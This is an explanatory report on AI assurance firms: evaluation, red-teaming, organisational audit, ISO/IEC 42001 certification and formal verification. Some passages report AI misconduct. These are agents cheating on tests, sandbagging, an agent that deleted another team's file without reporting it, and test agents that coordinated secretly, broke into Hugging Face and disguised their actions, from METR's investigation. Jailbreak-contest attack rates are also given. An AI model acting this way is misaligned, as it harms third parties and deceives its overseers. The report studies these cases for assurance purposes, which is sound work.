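# AI assurance as an investment category: audit, evaluation and verification firms

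## What AI assurance is and why outsiders provide it

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating an AI system, or the company that builds it, against stated claims or criteria, and communicating the result to people who cannot check for themselves. Those people include the hospitals and banks that buy AI tools, the insurers that cover them, regulators and investors. Start-ups, nonprofits, accounting and consulting firms, testing laboratories and government institutes do this work, and investors have started to treat the commercial suppliers as a category of company.

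The three verbs in that definition (measure, evaluate, communicate) come from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). The word "assurance" is older and comes from accountancy, where it has a stricter meaning. The IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, requires five elements in an assurance engagement: three separate parties (a practitioner, a responsible party and the intended users), a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. In such an engagement, one party makes a claim, an assessor gathers evidence and judges the claim against the criteria, and another party relies on the assessor's conclusion. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) uses the same five elements in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021).

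### The five parts in a hospital purchase

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI triage tool that moves worrying chest X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. The vendor's **claim** is that the tool accurately picks out abnormal scans.

Nobody can test that claim as it stands, because "accurately" could refer to sensitivity, the share of abnormal scans that the tool flags, or specificity, the share of normal scans that it doesn't flag. Raising one tends to lower the other. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* gives figures for three such tools, any of which a vendor could call accurate: one with 84.5% sensitivity and 86.1% specificity, one with 99.6% and 67.4%, and one with 47.0% and 92.0%. At those rates, in a set of 1,000 scans with 100 abnormal ones, the most sensitive tool would miss fewer than one abnormal scan and raise about 293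 false alarms, while the most specific would miss 53 and raise 72.

So the hospital needs a **criterion**, such as that the tool flags at least 95% of abnormal scans and no more than 20% of normal ones, on images from the hospital's own machines. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists what makes criteria suitable as relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Relevance is easy to get wrong. Epic, a company that sells health-record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a study by researchers at Michigan Medicine, tested the model on 27,697 patients and found an area under the curve of 0.63. That means a 63% chance that the model scores a random patient who develops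 sepsis above a random patient who does not, where a coin toss would give 50%. Epic's fact sheet put the figure at 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan news item, one of the researchers attributed the gap to different definitions of when sepsis begins, not to a botched analysis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients. Both figures could therefore be accurate under their own definitions, but only the researchers' figure was relevant to what a hospital needs to know.

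The **evidence** for the X-ray tool would be test results on scans that the vendor did not choose, and records of how the vendor updates the software. CDEI separates the quantity of evidence from its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Results from fifty thousand scans may have little relevance if they come from a clinic with younger patients and newer machines than the places where the tool will be used.

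Under the IAASB's rules, the assessor's **conclusion** can offer one of two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", the assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For "limited assurance", the assessor does less work and reports whether anything turned up to suggest a material misstatement. Researchers have proposed a separate four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for the most capable AI models. The hospital's board and clinicians are the parties who **rely** on the conclusion in this example. The vendor may also use the report, but the IAASB does not let it be the only user, so a test that a vendor commissions just for its own engineers is useful but is not assurance in the accountants' sense.

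### Evaluation, audit, certification and verification

People in the trade use four terms loosely, and they describe different jobs.

| Activity | What the assessor does | For the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures what a system can do or tends to do | Runs labelled scans through the tool and reports sensitivity and specificity |
| Audit | Examines a system or organisation against criteria and reaches a reasoned conclusion for others to rely on | Checks the vendor's tests, complaint records and update process, then concludes whether the accuracy claim holds |
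| Certification | Attests formally, usually for a limited time, that something meets a published standard | Issues a certificate to the tool, the vendor or the hospital |
| Technical verification | Establishes a precise claim by mathematical proof, cryptography or hardware evidence | Shows that the software running in the hospital is the version that the assessor tested |

Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, is a form of evaluation. Evaluations usually supply part of the evidence for an audit, and an audit may lead to a certificate. Technical verification gives the most certain answers, but it addresses the narrowest questions. CDEI points out that mathematical methods fail where the subject is ambiguous or subjective, so nobody can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair.

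Some AI certificates cover an organisation rather than a particular tool. *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) describes one awarded to a whole health system. The American College of Radiology's new programme likewise assesses how a facility governs, deploys and monitors AI, and will start with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026). Good governance ought to catch a bad tool eventually, but a certificate for it doesn't show that a particular tool can detect collapsed lungs.

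AI assurance has no settled vocabulary. Providers told the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, that there is no universally agreed definition of AI assurance services (*Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, 2024). In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for a mostly punitive look at a system's outcomes after deployment, and "assurance" for constructive work that also covers how the system is built. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want audits to examine a company's internal processes throughout development, which Kim and colleagues would call assurance. Brundage and colleagues also use "verification" for confirming any specific claim, with or without mathematics. Because usage varies, a buyer has to read a contract's scope clause to know what an "audit" covers.

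In first-party assessment, the developer checks its own system. In second-party assessment, the customer checks it, as when the hospital tests the tool before signing. A third-party assessor is neither the developer nor the customer, and still counts as a third party if the vendor pays its fee. CDEI believes the business interests of developers and buyers will often make first- and second-party assessment insufficient, because an outsider can't know whether the results are faithful.

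### Leaderboards, safety reports and consultants

A public leaderboard ranks AI models by their scores on a common test. It shares some features of assurance, since it has a criterion, evidence and thousands of people who rely on it. But it is evaluation rather than an audit, because it draws no conclusion about anybody's particular use. For example, the hospital cannot learn from a top score in medical question answering whether a tool will work on its X-rays. A leaderboard is third-party evaluation if its operator ran the tests, but not if developers sent in their own scores, a distinction that readers often overlook.

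When a frontier developer (a company building the most capable general-purpose models) publishes a safety report about its own model, the report counts as assurance in the UK government's broad usage. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), includes developers among those who can conduct assurance. The safety report fails the IAASB's test, since the practitioner and the responsible party are the same company. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, a company measures itself and an outside practitioner then checks the resulting statement for material errors. The safety report is best seen as that statement before the check. Some reports include findings by outside testers, and those passages are third-party evaluation. Even there, Brundage and colleagues note, the developer can substantially influence the timing,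 scope and publication of work that depends on non-public information.

Many consultancies both advise and audit, which makes them harder to classify. The IAASB puts consulting outside assurance because a consultant generally works only for the client's benefit and agrees the scope with the client. It also warns practitioners against using the words "assurance" or "audit" inappropriately in reports on such work. AI providers separate the two less strictly. The DRCF found that many of them identify weaknesses in a client's system and then offer solutions. It therefore makes more sense to classify each job than the firm. A consultancy that designs the hospital's procedure for monitoring the triage tool is giving advice. If it later audits that procedure, it is checking its own work, and anyone relying on the result should discount it accordingly. The UK government's guide adds a test based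 on criteria: "without standards we have advice, not assurance". By that test, much of what firms now sell as AI assurance is advice, and any count of assurance companies depends on how much consulting it includes.

### Information asymmetry and adverse selection

The seller of an AI system knows which tests it ran, which ones the system failed and what it never tested, while the buyer mostly knows what the seller chose to mention. Economists call this information asymmetry, and it can lower quality across the whole market. If buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, they will pay only what an average system is worth to them. Where that price does not cover the cost of careful development, careful developers leave the market or stop being careful. Average quality then falls, and the price falls with it. This is adverse selection, or the "market for lemons", after the slang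 for a defective used car.

Brundage and colleagues apply the argument to frontier AI. They argue that responsible developers bear higher safety costs, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less, but they do not measure this. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental evidence about buyers. The study put 330 people in a small simulated market. Each participant made 30 decisions, such as whether a skin image showed cancer or a hotel review was genuine, and could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins. Good systems were right 90% of the time, so they were worth 27 coins per decision on average. Bad systems, or "lemons", were right 15% of the time and worth 4.5 coins. The study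 assumed that a person working alone would be right 55% of the time, which is worth 16.5 coins.

In one version six of the ten systems were lemons. A blind pick was then worth

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins,

so a rational person would ignore AI entirely, the four excellent systems included. Now add an accuracy label that all four good systems carry, and two of the lemons as well. Two thirds of the labelled systems are good, a pick among them is worth 19.5 coins, and using AI pays again. The label is misleading a third of the time and it still rescues the market.

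Real participants behaved partly like this. Labels helped them avoid lemons, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it shrank when nine in ten systems were bad. But labels did not change how often people used AI overall. Even participants with full information delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. This weakens the common argument, which DSIT also makes, that assurance will increase adoption. The experiment supports the narrower claim that credible information helps people choose better systems. Because its labels were always truthful and its prices were fixed, it cannot show whether careful sellers leave the market.

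### Why publication is not enough

In theory, sellers should solve the problem themselves by disclosing quality, but in practice this stalls. If buyers can verify quality and disclosure costs nothing, the best seller will publish its results. Buyers then assume the silent sellers are worse, so the second-best publishes too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Erlei and colleagues call this the "unraveling" logic and review why it fails to play out. Sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad results, or make the product too complicated to compare. An AI company can do all of this by choosing which benchmarks to report.

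Even a fully candid developer should keep some evidence confidential, such as customers' data or details of safeguards that would help an attacker get round them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats for this reason. An outsider can read such material under a nondisclosure agreement and publish only the conclusion, as financial auditors do. The reader then has to trust the assessor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the assessor is competent and independent. The nonprofit Partnership on AI has made this one of its questions for 2026 in *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*.

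Other evidence is public but hard to interpret. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health chatbot on 60 patient cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. The paper reported that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed an emergency department. That figure represents 33 of 64 responses, all from four cases covering two conditions, asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a supplementary test on textbook emergencies such as stroke, the chatbot under-triaged none.

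The prompts also made the chatbot answer with a single letter from A to D. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mattered, using other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. On an asthma case of their own, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. But when they ran the original emergency cases through six models, the effect reversed, with under-triage at 17% in the original format and 50% in free text. All the free-text failures were advice to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as too slow.

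All of this is published, but a hospital manager who skimmed either abstract could misjudge how dangerous AI triage is. Working out what the numbers support takes clinical and statistical training and several free days.

Often there is no independent evidence. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review of research on health AI, found external or multicentre validation in only 5.5% of its core records. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, considers proving that the tools work a bigger obstacle for the industry than policy.

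### Who the outsiders are

Start-ups sell specialised testing and software, such as Holistic AI's platform for automated risk assessment. Some nonprofits, such as METR, evaluate frontier models, while others, such as ForHumanity, write criteria for auditors. Professional-services firms offer assurance alongside advice on governance, often to existing clients. Testing and certification bodies, such as UL Solutions, bring methods from product safety and check AI products or management systems against published standards. Government institutes, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit these institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

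## What assurance firms sell and how the work is done

Assurance suppliers sell five main services, and customers use each one to answer a different question. Few suppliers publish prices, but firms selling the same service tend to charge on the same basis.

| Service | The customer's question | What the customer receives | Usual basis of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and behaviour evaluation | What can this model do, and what does it tend to do? | Scores and a written interpretation | A fee per project; some nonprofits accept only free use of the model |
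| Red-teaming | Can somebody make this system misbehave? | Working attacks and how often they succeed | Day rates for expert teams, prize money for contests |
| Organisational audit | Does this company do what it claims to do? | Findings and a reasoned conclusion | Expected staff time |
| Certification | Does our management of AI meet a published standard? | A time-limited certificate | Auditor-days, which rise with headcount and scope |
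| Monitoring and governance software | Which AI systems do we run, and has anything changed? | Alerts, dashboards and stored records | An annual subscription |

### Evaluating a model

Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing a model, whether the model would let a criminal with little technical skill break into a small company's network. The developer gives an outside evaluator access to the model and some of its own test results.

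The evaluator starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. For example, the threat could be one untrained person with a month to spare and a few thousand dollars to spend on AI. The evaluator and the developer should also agree on what result would change the release decision. Otherwise, the evaluator can produce an accurate score that nobody knows how to act on.

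The evaluator then designs the tasks. It builds practice networks that resemble a small company's and asks human professionals to attempt them to learn how hard they are. It must also check that each task is possible, which is easy to get wrong. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which AI agents must break into programs by using a specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through that flaw, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An agent that doesn't cheat therefore can't score above 60–70%, and a reader who doesn't know this will mistake the limit for a weakness in the model. Impossible tasks also lead agents to look for ways to cheat.

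The evaluator then tries to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A criminal will use good tools and keep trying, so a test with poor tools and one attempt would understate the danger. Safeguards can also hide what a model can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of its models and letting cybersecurity and biosafety testers try them with and without safety mitigations. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This helped them look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected that it is being tested.

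The number of attempts matters a great deal. If a model succeeds 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Both 20% and 89% correctly describe the same model. The 89% figure is more relevant if the intruder can keep trying unnoticed, and the 20% figure is more relevant if the first failure sets off an alarm.

Running the tests is mostly automatic. Software launches the agent, records everything it does and checks whether it reached the goal, for example by retrieving a secret string from a practice network. Grading is harder, because an agent can retrieve the string without having the skill the task was meant to measure. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Somebody therefore has to read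 the transcripts of the passes. The failures need reading too, because a crashed server or a refusal gets the same score as a lack of ability. A model may also behave differently because it knows it is being watched, a problem evaluators described in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Suppose the model passes 30 of 50 tasks. Its score is 60%, with a standard error of

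√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 7 percentage points,

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. Even a score of zero leaves room for doubt: if a model fails all of 100 independent tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Running the same 50 tasks five times each does not turn them into 250 independent tasks, because a model that is good at one task will probably pass it every time. These intervals also cover only the luck of the draw. They don't include the chance that the practice networks are easier than real ones, or that another evaluator would have got more out of the model.

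The report should give the exact version of the model, the tools, the number of attempts, the budget and the safeguards in place, and then relate the results to the threat model. In an early account of its methods, UK AISI described independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. A new model, or an old model with better tools, needs a new evaluation, which brings evaluators repeat business.

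Sometimes an outside assessor cannot realistically run a test and instead reviews how the developer ran it. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know whether a malicious actor could retrain them to be dangerous in biology or hacking. This required large-scale training that few outsiders could carry out, so OpenAI did the training itself and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. This kind of methodology review costs less than a full evaluation, but the assessor depends on experiments that the developer ran.

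In another arrangement, OpenAI invited biology specialists to work through their own scenarios with a version of the model that answers any request, and to score how much the answers would help a novice. Experts can notice useful help that a fixed test would miss, but they can only guess what a novice could do with it.

METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the security company Irregular have supplied evaluations or benchmarks for OpenAI's models. OpenAI offers every outside assessor payment in cash, free model use or both, though some decline it. Payment never depends on the results.

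### Gray Swan's public tracker

An evaluator can also test models without a developer commissioning the work. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a free public record of its own tests. It holds 78 reports on individual models and 17 benchmarks, covering topics such as help with chemical weapons, flattery of users and cheating by agents.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a benchmark that measures whether agents cheat when nobody has asked them to misbehave. It has 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

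OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between the first and the last is far too large to be chance. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because each score is an average over only 25 scenarios. A model could score 8.0% by cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. The difference would matter to a company whose own work resembled one of those two scenarios.

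Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of models' training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking their quality. The company lets anyone reuse the charts and their data under an open licence, so the tracker earns nothing directly from its readers, though it presumably advertises the company's paid work.

### Red-teaming

A red team needs permission to attack the system, access to it, and a list of things it must never do. The testers try to produce the forbidden behaviour, a human or automated judge confirms each success, and the client fixes what it can. A careful team then attacks again, because a fix often blocks only the exact wording the testers used.

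Some firms have a few experts test a model by attacking it. Gray Swan also runs open contests in which thousands of people compete for prizes. In a month-long contest held with UK AISI in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 AI models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). The organisers set 44 harmful behaviours as targets and awarded $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 for each successful attack. This is very cheap labour, although the figure excludes the cost of staff and of running the models. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched its contests in October 2026 with a focus on AI agents and $300,000 in prize money.

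A model with a low attack success rate in such contests can still be broken by an attacker who tries many times. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,000 tries for a 95% chance of breaking the first model, and about 25 for the second. Making 1,000 tries by hand would be laborious, but a script could do it easily. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and copy one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

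A contest suits a general-purpose model better than a bank's internal assistant, because the bank is unlikely to give several thousand strangers access to it. The bank would more likely hire a small team under a confidentiality agreement to list the vulnerabilities it can find in the time available. An empty list may mean that the system is robust or that the team was weak.

### Auditing an organisation

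An evaluator tests the model, while an organisational auditor examines the company. A speaker on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, described a governance audit as covering a company's practices and how its staff operate, not only what the model does.

An auditor might check a developer's promise never to release a model until its safety team has approved it. The auditor works from policies, internal records and interviews. To make the promise checkable, the auditor first establishes who counts as the safety team, whether a limited release to a few customers counts as a release, and what a valid approval looks like. The auditor then needs a complete list of releases. This should come from the engineering system that puts models into service, because the safety team's own files would leave out any release that bypassed the team.

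The auditor draws a sample from that list, compares each approval date with the release date, and asks the people involved what they reviewed. Sampling limits what the auditor can conclude. If one release in ten had skipped the check, a random sample of 25 from a long list would miss every such case about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07). If one in twenty had, the sample would miss them all about 28% of the time. Finally, the auditor presents its findings to management, considers the reply and writes a conclusion.

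None of this requires testing the model, and the result can be quite different from an evaluation's. For example, a company may follow its release procedure perfectly and still approve a dangerous model.

Anthropic has started to give outside assessors the kind of access this work needs. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has access close to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of the company's reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. With this access, an auditor can look for records that nobody thought to send.

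Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that the field is ready for much of what people now call auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor may therefore have plenty of evidence but no clear claim to test and no criteria for testing it. Her objection is strong for a claim such as "the risk of losing control of this model is low", but weaker for the release promise above, which an auditor can check against a list of dates. Audits of frontier developers are thus likely to be most reliable on whether a company followed its procedures, which is easier to check than how dangerous its models are.

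### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The main certificate that assurance firms sell is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard first published in December 2023 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. A management system here means the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews by which an organisation runs some part of its business. The standard applies to companies that develop AI and to those that only use it.

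The requirements of ISO 42001 come in two parts, according to *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, a guide by the software vendor CyberSaint. Clauses 4 to 10 cover the management system itself, and an annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Each company uses a document called a Statement of Applicability to select the controls that apply to it, so two certified companies may have adopted different controls.

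Intertek Inform, which sells standards documents, describes the usual route to certification. The applicant compares its current practices with the standard, fills the gaps and carries out an internal audit. An outside certifier then audits its documentation and readiness in stage 1. In stage 2 the certifier samples the controls in operation, for instance by picking an AI system and asking for its risk assessment, change log and the name of the person responsible. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

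National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, and since 2025 they have had a dedicated standard for this, ISO/IEC 42006. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, it supplements the general rules for certifiers with requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. The British certifier BSI states on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that it holds accreditations from the UK and Dutch bodies. Schellman, a US firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued Anthropic's certificate.

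The certificate covers only the management system within a stated scope. ANSI, the American standards institute, says ISO/IEC 42001 "does not certify products or services". For the hospital's X-ray tool, a certificate could show that the vendor has a procedure for assessing the tool's risks, has someone responsible for it and keeps records of updates. But the vendor could measure a poor detection rate, record it properly, have the right manager accept it and still keep its certificate.

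BSI tells customers that ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard focuses on organisational practices, whereas the EU's AI Act is aimed at the development and use of individual AI systems.

Companies' announcements are not always so careful. ServiceNow, a business-software company, refers to "certified AI services" and says in a footnote that the certificate's scope is limited to its AI management system. Salesforce announced "ISO 42001 accreditation for Agentforce, Einstein (AI Platform) and Slack AI", three of its products, and said this reaffirmed its commitment to managing AI in compliance with the law. "Accreditation" is the wrong word, since that is what certifiers receive. Naming the products is defensible, because a certificate's scope specifies which AI systems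 the company manages under the standard, but a customer could easily conclude that an auditor had tested how Agentforce behaves. A buyer who wants to know what a certificate is worth should ask for its scope and the Statement of Applicability.

### Monitoring and governance software

A large company may run hundreds of AI systems, including some its lawyers don't know about. Governance software starts with an inventory of those systems and their owners. Staff then record what each system does and how risky it is, and the software collects evidence such as test results and approvals. Monitoring tools add a live connection to the systems and send an alert when a measurement crosses a limit the customer has set. Holistic AI sells a platform of this general type. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the nonprofit Transluce offers both evaluations and Docent, a tool for analysing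 the behaviour of AI agents.

These products monitor for changes, which a one-off evaluation cannot do, but they often can't identify the cause. In the hospital's set of 1,000 scans with 100 abnormal ones, a tool that just met the criterion would flag about 275. If it began to flag 400, the software could raise an alarm within days. A radiologist would then have to read a sample of the scans to determine whether the tool had deteriorated, the hospital had bought a new X-ray machine or a bad flu season had brought in more sick patients.

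Software of this kind is a tool for assurance. It produces records from which someone else must draw a conclusion, and a customer that runs it is checking itself.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's inquiry into the agents' behavior is one of the best-documented engagements in the field. Two METR employees, including Cotra, conducted it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

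OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions on July 29, and METR published its report four weeks later. The questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The parties left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were.

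The investigation was planned for two days at OpenAI's offices but grew to six, over three visits, because the first set of data was too narrow. OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attackers behaved but provides little evidence about agents that stayed out of the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a message board to communicate secretly. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also received a copy of the message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

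METR took no fee, in line with its policy, but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used roughly $400,000 worth. That is about $300 per transcript, or $22,000 per investigator per day on site. Wages for three specialists for the whole month would probably have been much less. A firm that charged for such an inquiry would have to pass on the computing bill or, like METR, have the company under investigation cover it.

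The money was spent on reading transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute at first, 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If the average transcript had five million tokens, one pass through all of them would take about two hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. Investigators have to go back to the transcripts repeatedly with new questions, so the limit determined how many questions the team could ask in six days.

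No human could have read all this in the time available, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one failed to spell out that an action was plainly malicious.

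About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that the investigators used for their analysis. METR noticed no lies in the analysis, but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

The inquiry still found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some of their actions in the record, though every case METR found was a small trial.

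The investigators also tested whether their evidence was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the data included a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Financial auditors make the same kind of check when they trace invoices to the ledger. Because of this check, the main counts are better supported than the account of the agents' motives, which relied more on passages that the AI analysts had selected. METR warns that the analysts' biases probably coloured its impressions.

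About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since cut off access to, so nobody could test how it behaved in a similar situation. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. An inquiry that also traced root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's summary of METR's outline for such work.

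This was an investigation in which METR answered factual questions, some of them provisionally. It was not an assurance engagement by the accountants' definition, because METR had no criteria to judge OpenAI against and gave no opinion on whether the company had met any. An auditor of OpenAI's safeguards could have used the findings as evidence, but would first have had to decide what adequate safeguards were.

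### What firms can sell more than once

Some of this work produces things a firm can reuse, and some has to be done from scratch for every client. The mix greatly affects profit margins.

| Service | Made once, sold or used many times | Done again for each client or model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test tasks, software that runs them, automatic graders | Threat model, elicitation, reading transcripts, interpretation |
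| Red-teaming | Collected attacks, contest platform, pool of testers | Attacks on the client's own tools and data, retests after repairs |
| Organisational audit | Checklists, standard questions | Interviews, samples of records, the conclusion |
| Certification | Training courses, audit procedures | Stage 1 and 2 audits, yearly visits |
| Software | The product itself | Connection to the client's systems, choice of alert limits |

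Gray Swan reuses its testing work extensively. It builds benchmarks from attacks found in its contests and runs them on each new model release. By December 2026 it had results for 54 models on its test of safeguards against biological misuse. After the first model, testing each additional one adds little cost beyond computing time and some checking.

Test material wears out as developers patch the holes that attacks exploit, tasks leak into training data, and models improve until they all pass. An evaluator can sell a good benchmark many times, but has to keep producing new ones.

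METR's investigation was mostly work that nobody can resell. The template was reusable, since six of the seven questions closely matched ones in an outline METR had already published. But the transcripts, the interviews and the weeks spent working out what the agents were doing were specific to that incident.

AI analysts can make this work cheaper, and products like Docent automate part of the reading, but METR's experience suggests that the saving is smaller than it looks. The agents read far more than the three people working with them could have, but those people then had to work out which parts of a thousand pages to believe.

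## Verification by proof, cryptography and hardware

METR's investigators had to judge what their evidence meant. Some narrower claims about AI systems need less judgement because a computer can check them. Formal verification can show that a program obeys a written rule on every input, a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, and hardware attestation can show which software a chip started.

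### Formal verification

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. In the hospital's triage software, one part reorders the X-ray queue after the model has flagged the worrying scans. Its specification could require every flagged scan to come before every unflagged one. A tester would try the program on sample queues, but a queue of 60 scans has 2⁶⁰ possible patterns of flags, about a billion billion, so nearly all would go untried. A proof can cover queues of every length, for example by showing that the rule holds for an empty queue and that, if it holds for some queue, it still holds after the program inserts one more scan.

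Engineers write such proofs in languages like Lean, which let a computer check every step. Pant (2026) explains in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that some tools search for a proof, backtracking when an attempt fails, and a small independent program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. This separation is useful when AI writes the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that if a language model produces nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

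The checker can't determine whether the specification is the right one. A program that deletes every scan satisfies the rule for the X-ray queue, since an empty queue has no unflagged scan ahead of a flagged one. The hospital also needs to require that the output contain exactly the scans that went in. Some developers have AI write the specification too, from a plain-language description, but Pebblebed's *Logical Intelligence* points out that this moves, but doesn't answer, the question of what people intended.

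A proof therefore establishes that a program meets a given specification, assuming that the mathematical model of the programming language and machine is accurate and that the checker works. Checkers occasionally fail. Pebblebed describes a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that passed Lean only because of a bug in Lean. Rechecking proofs independently reduces this risk, and the Lean project lists a tool for doing so called Comparator, launched in June 2026.

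The main cost of formal verification has always been expert labour. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as its code. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

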